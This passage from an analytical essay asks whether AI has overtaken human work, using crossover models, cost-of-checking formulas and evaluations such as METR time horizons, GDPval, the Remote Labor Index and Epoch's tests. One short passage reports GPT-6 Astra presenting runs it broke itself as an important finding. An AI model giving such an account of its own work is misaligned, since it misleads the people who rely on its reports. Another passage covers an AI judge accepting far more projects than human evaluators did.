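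Computer displays illustrate how this begins. Monitor makers competed mainly on resolution, but liquid-crystal displays had the added advantage of being compact. A cathode-ray tube doesn't fit in a laptop, so laptop buyers had to accept whatever picture quality a flat screen could give. Buyers like these can support a technology until it is good enough for everyone else.

If buyers need a fixed level of performance, R, the newcomer reaches it after ln(R / N) / kN years, however fast the incumbent improves. In the earlier example, the incumbent was eight times better and the newcomer improved at 0.50 a year. If most buyers need only a third of what the incumbent offers today, the newcomer is good enough for them after 2.0 years, but the crossover takes 4.6, so a forecaster who waited for the crossover would be more than two years late.

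Online music fits Christensen's argument quite well. The compressed files that people shared in 1999 generally sounded worse than CDs, but listeners could get one song at a time without leaving the house. Adoption came before the crossover in sound quality. Benson and Magee's measure can't show this, because it counts a minute of compressed music as equal to a minute of uncompressed music.

Benson and Magee hypothesize that adoption speeds up when the new technology satisfies some customers. Christensen's argument is compatible with that wording, but it conflicts with the assumption that makes the hypothesis usable, which is that the incumbent's performance can stand in for what customers need.

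It isn't clear how common such cases are. Sood and Tellis (2010), in *Demystifying Disruption*, argue that the theory of disruption lacks precise definitions, has been tested too little, and tends to be circular, since people call a technology disruptive once it has disrupted something. To avoid picking convenient examples, they studied all 36 main technologies in seven markets.

They found that new entrants whose technology started out worse than the dominant one accounted for only 8% of the cases in which a new technology overtook the old one in performance, and for 25% of the cases in which a firm using a new technology overtook the market leader. Technologies that started out worse also weren't cheaper, contrary to what Christensen's account suggests.

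These figures count against the popular story of a small newcomer displacing a large established firm with a cheap, inferior product, but they don't settle when adoption took off relative to the crossover. The 8% is a share of technologies that eventually overtook the incumbent in performance, so it leaves out any that won the market without catching up, as well as cases where established firms introduced an inferior technology themselves.

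### When the lead changes hands more than once

Sood and Tellis also distinguish between a new technology passing the old one in performance and passing it in market share. Either can happen without the other. At the time of their study, incandescent bulbs still dominated the lighting market although other kinds of lamp had long outperformed them, so adoption of those lamps came well after the crossover, if at all.

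A crossover may not last. Sood and Tellis found that performance often stood still for years and then jumped, so two technologies could swap places repeatedly. Gas-discharge lamps, for example, stagnated and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost two decades, a large improvement put gas-discharge lamps ahead again.

A forecaster who had correctly dated the first crossover between those lamps, and assumed it was the only one, would have been wrong about which technology stayed ahead. Buyers have reason to be cautious about a narrow lead, especially when switching is expensive and the other technology may regain the lead before the investment has paid for itself. It would therefore be more useful to forecast when the newcomer will be so far ahead that the incumbent couldn't regain the lead with one ordinary jump in performance. In markets like lighting,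 that date could be many years after the first crossover.

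## Has AI overtaken human work, and by which measure?

Whether AI is ahead of people depends on whether the measure is quality, speed, cost or reliability. This makes the comparison much harder than one between two kinds of lamp, which researchers can compare by how much light each gives per watt. An AI model can finish a task sooner and for less money than a person, yet produce something nobody would accept. It can also do better work than a person on most attempts but fail badly on the others. For a buyer, all four measures affect what an acceptable result costs.

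### When trying AI first saves money

Suppose a company needs a piece of work that a person would do for h dollars. It tries AI first, which costs c, and pays someone v to check the result. The result is acceptable with probability p. If it isn't, the company discards it and pays the person h after all. On average the company spends

c + v + (1 − p) × h

Trying AI first saves money when this is less than h, which simplifies to

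c + v < p × h

The company pays c + v on every task, and p × h is the human work it avoids on average.

Suppose an attempt by the AI costs $10, checking it costs $40, and having a person do the task costs $200. If the AI succeeds seven times in ten, trying it first and giving its failures to the person costs an average of $110 a task, which saves $90. If it succeeds only twice in ten, the average is $210, so going straight to the person is cheaper. Trying the AI first breaks even at a success rate of 25%. The economic crossover can therefore come well before AI's work is as good as a person's.

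The same condition applies if the company keeps trying until a result passes. If every attempt has the same chance of success, an acceptable result costs (c + v) / p on average. That is $71 at a success rate of 70% and $250 at 20%, compared with $200 for the person. In the crossover formula, the performance gap G would be (c + v) / (p × h), which falls below one when it becomes cheaper to try AI first.

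Cheaper AI makes little difference in this example. If the AI were free, the break-even success rate would fall only from 25% to 20%, whereas halving the cost of checking would lower it to 15%. Checking also limits AI's advantage. Even with a free model that never failed, each task would cost $40 as long as someone had to check it. The number of acceptable results per dollar therefore can't keep growing at a steady rate, as the crossover formula assumes, unless checking gets cheaper too.

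The condition treats a failed attempt as worthless, which is often too harsh. If a person can repair the AI's work for $100 instead of starting again, then at a success rate of 20% the average cost is $130, and trying AI first pays after all. On the other hand, the condition assumes that the checker catches every failure. Suppose the checker misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure later costs the company $10,000. At a success rate of 70%, the average cost then rises from $110 to $404. A company in that position should keep paying the person. (People make mistakes too, of course, and leaving those out makes the comparison a little unfair to AI.)

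### How long a task can AI complete?

Measurements of AI's success rate are best developed for software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI model try each task six times and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours. The AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes.

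In early 2026 METR published a new set of estimates, Time Horizon 1.1, based on more tasks than before. The horizon is 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 (March 2023), an hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025), and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). METR estimates that the horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

The figure for Opus 4.5 is rough, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, so its current figures differ somewhat from these.

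Half the time is a low success rate for many purposes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = (50% horizon) × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here β describes how sharply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes would have an 80% horizon of 80 minutes and a 99% horizon of about three minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones. Under this formula, though, the same model can look impressive to a buyer who can easily check its work and nearly useless to one who can't tolerate a failure.

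The curve also averages over tasks that take people the same time but differ a lot in difficulty for AI. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying is therefore less useful than (c + v) / p implies. However, a company that learns which tasks a model handles reliably can give it only those and get a much higher success rate than the average.

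METR's tasks are also easier than most paid work, because they come with clear instructions and a computer can score the results. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that its success rate dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. METR's results fairly compare AI with a freelancer or new employee who knows nothing about the project. A programmer who has worked on the same software for years would often need less time than METR's figures imply.

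### Extrapolating to a month of work

A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month. For the 50% horizon to grow from 320 minutes to 167 hours, it has to increase 31-fold, which takes almost exactly five doublings. Counting from the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the date depends on which of METR's doubling times one uses:

| Doubling time | Period METR used | 50% horizon reaches 167 hours |
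|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | February 2027 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | September 2027 |
| 196 days | 2019 to 2025 | July 2028 |

METR rounds the last of these to seven months, which would give October 2028. The doubling times differ because progress has sped up. The date also depends on the starting point. Using the ends of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 moves the September 2027 date to April 2027 or January 2028.

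None of these dates is a crossover date in Benson and Magee's sense, because METR uses people only to measure how long a task takes. It counts the time of those who completed the task and doesn't factor in how often people succeed. Nobody has measured how often people succeed at these hypothetical month-long tasks, so the AI's 50% success rate can't be compared with a human one. The horizon also leaves out the cost of running the model and checking its work.

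The calculation is actually the one for buyers who need a fixed level of performance, ln(R / N) / kN, with R set at 167 hours. The forecaster chose that requirement. Setting R to a 40-hour week would move the date about nine months earlier, from September 2027 to December 2026.

METR can't confirm whether the newest models are still on the trend. In May 2026 it added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a published time horizon. If the horizon doubled every 131 days, it would have passed 16 hours in June 2026 and would reach about 39 hours by early December.

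METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the task set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do most of it. Adding longer tasks is expensive because someone has to write each one and pay skilled people to spend days on it. The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* adds that most real tasks longer than 16 hours aren't fully self-contained. So even if METR could afford to test models on a self-contained, month-long task, it might be a poor guide to a month of ordinary work.

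### Office documents and freelance projects

Tests that compare AI directly with people on other kinds of work give results that seem to contradict one another. In February 2026 the best AI model matched or beat professionals on 74% of tasks in one test and on only 4% in another.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied its 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's work with the professional's and pick the better one or declare a tie. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%, so it matched or beat the professional in 74% (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks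 tell us?*).

The 4% comes from the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients on the website Upwork. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported that in October 2025 the best AI agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

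Since both tests compare AI with a professional, the type of work probably explains most of the difference. GDPval's tasks mainly involve producing documents and spreadsheets. The Remote Labor Index has more 3D modelling, animation, design and other work that evaluators can judge visually, which AI is weaker at.

Brand and Burnham suggest that the longer projects, which took freelancers 29 hours on average, also help explain the low scores. Later results make that less likely. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that AI did no worse on projects that took people longer. AI couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but it finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. A time horizon therefore can't summarise what AI can do across freelance work.

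By July 2026 the best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Better test conditions probably account for some of the rise. The agents now had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than thirty professional applications, and a second agent to criticise their drafts. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 of the projects because American export controls had interrupted the test. If Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects, it would still have scored 14.6%.

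At this score, trying Fable 5 first on every project would lose money unless it usually spent much less than the $150 per project that the Center for AI Safety allowed. Clients paid an average of $600 for these projects, so a 15.8% chance of success is worth about $95, and checking the results would add to the cost. The loss would be greater on a typical project, since Scale AI, which helped to develop the test, puts the median value at only $200.

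But for a $2,000 project, the same chance of success is worth $316, which leaves at least $166 for checking. If AI really does no worse on longer projects, it could pay to try AI first on the most expensive freelance work, even while it still fails five times out of six. A client would also have to accept a delay of up to a day.

### Work inside an organisation

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both give the AI everything it needs at the start, whereas employees usually have to find the relevant information and work out what their colleagues want. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested this on its own work.

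In February 2026, an Epoch AI researcher tried to hand several of his tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, he gave AI a 5% chance of successfully producing a data analysis article by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2028 or early 2029, even with two rounds of comments from staff.

Epoch then built a larger test, the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* how six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

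The two best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that this doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the work. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. The models did fairly well at coding and data analysis but had trouble with tasks that required judgement. For example, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

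Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for an employee, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI ability.

For the cost condition, the success rate on these tasks is therefore close to zero. Whether using AI for them saves money depends on what it costs to have a person repair a result that meets two thirds of the criteria. If the missing third is the part that requires judgement, repairing it could take almost as long as starting again.

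The Automation Reports also leave out some of the work AI has taken over. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, AI will keep failing the test even as it becomes able to do a larger share of Epoch's work. The test is also small and covers a single employer, so other offices could get quite different results.

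### Checking is still expensive

In one Remote Labor Index project, the client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. Someone who looked only at the picture might well have accepted it. An evaluator had to open the 3D model in the right software to catch the problem.

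Using AI to check AI would lower the cost of checking, but it doesn't yet work well enough on these projects. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it against human decisions on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators accepted 6.3%. A client who relied on the judge would have been wrong about at least roughly two thirds of the projects it accepted. The judge ranked the models in the right order, however, so it could be useful for tracking progress.

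Mistakes in research can be just as hard to see. In Epoch's test, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reader of the write-up would have had to look at the experiment itself to notice the mistake.

As AI improves, checking its work could become easier because there are fewer mistakes to fix, or harder because the remaining ones are less obvious. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, gives some support to the second possibility in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He says the model's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or made-up facts, and are therefore harder to describe. If they are also harder to find, extra checking will offset some of what a company gains from a higher success rate.

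### Speed and price

AI's clearest lead over humans is in speed and price. According to OpenAI's summary of *GDPval*, the best models are roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than the experts. That comparison covers only running the model and excludes the human time needed to instruct it, check its work and fix mistakes.

Still, with a lead that large, AI can save money even when its work is expensive to check. If AI costs 1% as much as the expert, 74% of its results are acceptable and the expert redoes the rest, trying AI first saves money as long as checking costs less than 73% of the expert's fee. On a seven-hour task, that is about five hours of an equally well-paid colleague's time. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts took about 109 minutes to review a model's output, compared with about 404 minutes to do the task. Checking at that rate costs 27% of the fee, so trying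 AI first would cost a little over half as much as the expert, instead of a hundredth. The 74% is only a rough estimate of the success rate, because an expert can prefer the professional's version when both are good enough, or the AI's when neither is.

*The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is also falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. The best model can still be expensive, because it is usually a new one. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that the price of Fable 5.2 isn't justified for many tasks. A company might therefore find that the cheap model fails too often and the good one costs too much, though falling prices should eventually solve this.

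Models can get faster without getting worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task.

### Which work has AI overtaken?

AI has overtaken people on some well-defined tasks, but the date depends on the measure:

| Kind of work | Measure | AI ahead since |
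|---|---|---|
| Self-contained software tasks of about an hour | Cost per acceptable result | Probably early 2025 |
| Self-contained office tasks | Cost per acceptable result | Probably August 2025 or earlier |
| Self-contained office tasks | Experts' preference | Late 2025 |
| Basic charts at Epoch | Acceptable at the first attempt, most of the time | October 2026 at the latest |
| Freelance projects, mostly visual | Quality a client would accept | Not as of July 2026 |
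| Other research and design work at Epoch | Standard for an employee | Not as of November 2026 |

The software date is an inference from METR's time horizons. A model succeeds half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, so trying it first saves time on average if running it and checking its work take less than half as long as a person would need for the task. GPT-4's horizon in 2023 was 3.5 minutes, which left less than two minutes, barely enough to explain the task and read the answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7's horizon in February 2025 was one hour, which left half an hour. A programmer can often read and test an hour's worth of code in that time, but METR's tasks are tidy, and the model would be less reliable on a real project.

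More recent prices suggest that the advantage has held. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra cost $7.09 per coding task at its highest setting and scored 62 on an index of three coding tests. If we treat that score as a 62% success rate and assume that checking each attempt costs $50, a successful result costs about $92. If only half of the successful results were good enough to use, each usable one would cost about $184. Either way, AI would be cheaper than a well-paid programmer who needs several hours for the same task.

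The dates for office work come from the GDPval scores of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, from 2024, matched or beat the expert in 13.7% of comparisons, and GPT-5, from August 2025, did so almost three times as often, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Experts still won most comparisons with GPT-5. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, won 50% of its comparisons and lost 29% at its highest reasoning setting. AI probably overtook people earlier on cost per acceptable result. Given the review times that Patwardhan and colleagues measured, trying AI first saves money once about 28% of its results are acceptable. If matching or beating the expert counts as acceptable, GPT-4o fell well short of that threshold and GPT-5 passed it.

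None of this means AI has overtaken a whole occupation. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI earned top scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, people would delegate more tasks to it and spend more of their time planning and checking. A company could save money on many separate tasks this way and still need the employee who used to do them.

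## Did commercial use of AI take off where AI overtook the incumbent?

AI overtook the incumbent on at least one measure in weather forecasting, radiology and software, but commercial use followed at very different speeds. Coding agents spread within about a year of the estimated crossover. Weather centres took roughly two years to put AI forecasts into regular service, and they still run the older models. In radiology, an AI model beat specialists at diagnosing one condition in 2017, yet demand for radiologists has kept growing.

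### Weather forecasting

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how air, heat and moisture will move through it. A machine-learning model instead learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. Training this model takes a lot of computing, but each forecast afterwards takes very little.

Researchers published several AI weather models in 2022 and 2023, including Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast. Forecasters score a model by comparing its predictions of variables such as wind and temperature with what happened. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, say that these models match or outperform physics-based ones when each makes a single best forecast. That puts the crossover at about 2023.

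The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running its AI model, AIFS, as a regular service on 25 February 2025. According to ECMWF (2025), AIFS beats the best physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The American weather agency, NOAA, followed with [a suite of AI models] on 17 December 2025.

One of these is a version of GraphCast that NOAA tuned on its own data. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports a reduction in computing of up to 99.7%.

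Official use began about two years after the crossover. The launch dates are only a stand-in for when adoption took off, because they don't show how many forecasters rely on the AI output. Both services are also public bodies, so the case can't show whether a crossover makes companies compete.

Neither agency has switched off its physics-based models. AIFS starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and it still needs ECMWF's older system to produce that estimate by combining a recent short-range forecast with about 60 million observations. ECMWF is working on removing this dependence, and its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a real-time trial of AI forecasts made directly from observations.

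The older, physics-based model also gives more detail. When AIFS launched with a grid spacing of 28 km, the older model's was 9 km, giving it almost ten times as many grid cells over the same area. The centre's AI model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead is still experimental (Snell, 2026, *AIFS-SUBS*).

Even where AI outperforms the incumbent, using both can work better than using AI alone. NOAA also runs a hybrid that pools forecasts from AI and physics-based models. In early checks, the hybrid consistently beat either kind alone, according to Particle.news' *NOAA Deploys AI Weather Models, Including First Hybrid Ensemble*.

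In Benson and Magee's model, the two technologies compete for the same buyer. But an AI forecast that uses a thousandth of the energy adds only about 0.1% to the energy bill of a centre that already runs a physics-based one. The centre can therefore run both, so AI can spread without displacing the incumbent.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five to ten years. A year later, researchers released CheXNet, a model they had trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that the model can detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. It is free and takes less than a second per scan.

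AI, then, was ahead at this task on accuracy, speed and price by 2017. Yet the average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025 and demand was growing fast, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites figures from the job site Indeed showing more radiology jobs in 2025 than five years earlier. Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly.

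One reason is that detecting pneumonia is a small part of reading a chest X-ray, which may also show a tumour, a broken rib or a misplaced tube. Most AI tools look for a single finding on a single type of scan, according to Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, so someone still has to look for everything else. Rad AI sells software to radiologists, so it has an interest in their staying employed.

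This makes checking slow. A radiologist who has to examine the whole image anyway spends about as long checking the AI as reading the scan without it, so even a free and perfectly accurate pneumonia detector saves almost nothing. It may still catch something the radiologist would have missed.

Liability gives hospitals a reason to keep radiologists reading scans. A patient whose cancer goes unnoticed can sue the doctor who read the scan. If no doctor read it, the hospital or the software company may have to pay, and neither may want that risk. Rad AI quotes a doctor who says that radiologists' salaries make up less than 1% of hospital operating costs, so replacing them would save relatively little. The figure may understate the possible saving, since many American radiologists work for separate practices.

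Regulation slows the change further. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews imaging software for particular uses, so a developer can't get a pneumonia detector approved and then sell it as a general replacement for a radiologist. The agency has approved hundreds of imaging models, according to the law firm Reed Smith, but hospitals are still short of radiologists. Approval and clear liability rules are complements in Adner and Kapoor's sense, because a buyer needs them before a better technology is useful.

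Radiologists also do much besides reading images. They advise other doctors on which scan to order, discuss results with them, and use imaging to guide needles during biopsies. Suppose reading takes half of a radiologist's day and AI halves the time it takes. That would free a quarter of the day, enough to handle a third more patients. If the number of scans grew by 5% a year, it would use up the extra capacity in about six years, and hospitals would again need more radiologists.

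We can't date the takeoff in AI adoption from job numbers, because they measure replacement, and AI could be spreading as an aid while hospitals hire more people. Reed Smith describes growing use of the approved models. But Issue Number One (2026) reported in May that the algorithms need extensive oversight and validation, and that AI wasn't yet arriving fast enough to relieve radiologists' workloads. Nine years after CheXNet, any takeoff has had little effect on radiologists.

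### Coding agents

Software supports the hypothesis best. AI probably became cheaper than a programmer for self-contained tasks of about an hour in early 2025. Coding agents, which edit files and run tests instead of only suggesting the next line, went on sale at almost the same time. GitHub launched one in February 2025, and Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code the same month.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked how often Claude Code appears as an author or signatory of commits, which are saved sets of code changes. Its share of all public commits on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, rose from nothing to above 5% in the year to early 2026, so it must have passed Benson and Magee's 1% threshold within about a year of the crossover. The true share of AI-written code was probably higher, because many programmers submit an agent's work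 under their own names.

The match is weaker if the newcomer is taken to be AI coding tools in general. GitHub's Copilot, which originally just completed code as the programmer typed, launched in June 2022 and was the first such tool to become widely used. AI was therefore spreading among programmers more than two years before it could complete an hour-long task reliably enough to be cost-effective. As with songs and albums, the result depends on what the forecaster chooses to count.

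Some programmers also adopted agents before the agents helped them. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* recounts a METR trial from early 2025 in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on software they knew well, although they believed it had made them faster. METR's later estimates weren't reliable enough to show whether the tools had since begun to help. For these developers, the crossover hadn't happened by early 2025, but adoption could come first because people buy based on the performance they perceive.

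Anthropic's revenue also roughly indicates when use took off. The table combines figures from Fortune (2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | $0.79 billion | |
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | about 78% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | about 84% a quarter, averaged over two |
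| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | about 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $17 billion | about 47% |

Revenue rose twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It was already growing around 80% a quarter in 2025, and growth accelerated in the spring of 2026. That was about a year after the crossover for hour-long tasks, and by then AI could handle much longer ones. Steady percentage growth always seems to bend sharply upward on a chart with a linear scale, and the bend moves when the chart covers a different period, so the apparent bend at the start of 2026 is not a reliable sign of when growth accelerated.

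The later slowdown doesn't necessarily mean the market was filling up. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, and with the same usage, growth would still have slowed to about 52%.

Revenue is also an imperfect measure of adoption because it covers everything Anthropic sells, and some of the growth may have come at competitors' expense. Spending can also stay small while AI does a lot of work. Business users who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). That may mean they use AI very little. But if AI costs a hundredth as much as an expert, as OpenAI found for office tasks, $75 could pay for attempts at $7,500 worth of expert work.

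### Why more code doesn't mean as much more software

Even where adoption was fast, the gain in finished software has been much smaller than the gain in code. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared the change in output of each developer who adopted an AI tool with that of a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They used earlier developers because people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

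The table gives the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

| What the developer produced | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

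So commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work at each later stage, where someone has to review the changes, fit them together and decide what to ship. They model how much of a gain passes from one stage to the next as

gain at the next stage = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here A is the factor by which output rose at the earlier stage, θ is how strongly the next stage depends on that output, and ρ reflects how well extra code can substitute for human effort. Fitting the model to the autocomplete results gave a θ of 0.75 and a ρ of about −3, which makes code a poor substitute.

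With these values, doubling the output of one stage raises the output of the next by 43%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 59%. Five steps separate a line of code from a release, so unlimited code would increase releases by about 9%. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.3, and the model predicts that this would increase releases by almost as much. Programmers were therefore already close to the largest increase in releases that faster typing could achieve.

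Agents do better because they also help with the later stages, for example by preparing pull requests. The model assumes that programmers don't move their time from writing code to reviewing it. In practice they can, so the limits are probably too strict.

The 30% figure is uncertain. Releases rose by about 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but hardly at all among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's agent. Developers may also adopt tools when they are about to get busy, which could explain some of the effect attributed to AI. Even people who started using Docker, a packaging tool without AI, made 23% more commits in the long run. The commit data also end in March 2026, before the release of the newest models.

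The app stores show a similar pattern at a later stage. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps got no more total use in their first three months than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or users may not be finding them. These figures exclude software that companies build for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit.

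A modest gain in finished software can still justify fast adoption. If a programmer costs $200,000 a year and an agent makes them 30% more productive, the gain is worth about $60,000 a year, far more than many companies would need to spend on the agent. Adoption can therefore start to rise sharply long before AI could replace the programmer, and that rise is weak evidence of how much the work as a whole has changed.

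### Why markets cross at different dates

Markets also differ in whether AI is worth its price. Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis observed that many tasks don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. AI can therefore start to pay for itself in one market years before it does in another.

Suppose AI succeeds half the time at two tasks, and checking its work costs a quarter of what a person would charge for the task. Trying AI first then saves money on average if an attempt costs less than a quarter of the person's fee. That limit is $50 for a task with a $200 fee and $7.50 for one with a $30 fee. At $20 an attempt, AI already saves money on the first task but not the second. If the price of an attempt halves every year, AI will start to save money on the second task in about 17 months, almost three years after it did on the first.

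A new model can shorten the wait abruptly. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A cut of that size would take the $20 attempt to $12, and a second would take it just below $7.50.

AI won't necessarily overtake the incumbent first in the most valuable work, because that work is often harder and mistakes in it do more damage. SemiAnalysis built a test called GDPx from 206 tasks in fields where it expects the best models to matter most, such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. It deliberately left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest, at 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 at 16.4%. Safety filters that block some requests lower both scores. Still, buyers in these fields can afford the best model but often can't yet get an acceptable result from it.

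### What is left of the hypothesis

| Field | Crossover and measure | When use took off | The incumbent in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | About 2023, forecast scores | 2025, judging by official launches | Runs beside AI and supplies its starting point |
| Radiology | 2017, detecting pneumonia | No clear date | Still in short supply |
| Software | Probably early 2025, cost of hour-long tasks | Between 2025 and spring 2026 | Reviews and releases AI-written code |

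A prediction that commercial use would take off within a year of AI winning on a standard test would have been right for software, too early for weather forecasting and badly wrong for radiology. Winning on a standard test therefore does not reliably predict when commercial use will take off.

A narrower claim still fits the evidence, which is that use takes off once AI costs less than the incumbent per acceptable result, including the costs of checking and of liability for mistakes. Software passed that point in 2025, and radiology as a whole hasn't reached it. But a forecaster can explain away any counterexample by blaming slow adoption on a cost that the measure left out. The claim can be properly tested only if the forecaster names and estimates the costs before seeing how adoption went.

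Of the three cases, software deserves the most weight in predicting what frontier labs will do, because the labs sell coding agents directly and earn a lot from them. It is also the case where the crossover gives the least warning. Demirer and colleagues found that new users of Claude Code increased sharply around the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Adoption of Codex jumped in June, when OpenAI gave it internet access, a change that a test of the underlying model wouldn't detect. When one launch both improves performance and attracts users, a forecaster who waits to observe the crossover will see it at almost the same time as the sharp rise in adoption.

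## Can a steady rate describe AI progress that comes in jumps?

The crossover formula assumes that performance rises a little every day, but the AI that buyers can use improves only when a company releases a better model. A steady rate still describes progress fairly well when it averages over many tests and several companies. It describes progress on any single task poorly, because the timing of one release can move the crossover by a year.

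### Steps and waits

Sood and Tellis had found that a technology's performance often stands still for years and then jumps. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) built a forecasting model around this pattern, called Step And Wait. The model separately estimates how large the next improvement will be and how long it will take to arrive. In the model, performance is flat between improvements.

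Both parts combine the technology's own history with the history of other technologies. Leaving out some adjustments, the expected wait is

(n × own average wait + w × general average wait) / (n + w)

Here n is the number of recorded waits for this technology, and w is a weight that the researchers estimate from the whole sample. A new technology has no recorded waits, so its forecast is the general average. Suppose a technology has had three waits averaging 4 months, the general average is 24 months and w is 2. The expected wait is then 12 months. Step sizes are forecast in a similar way.

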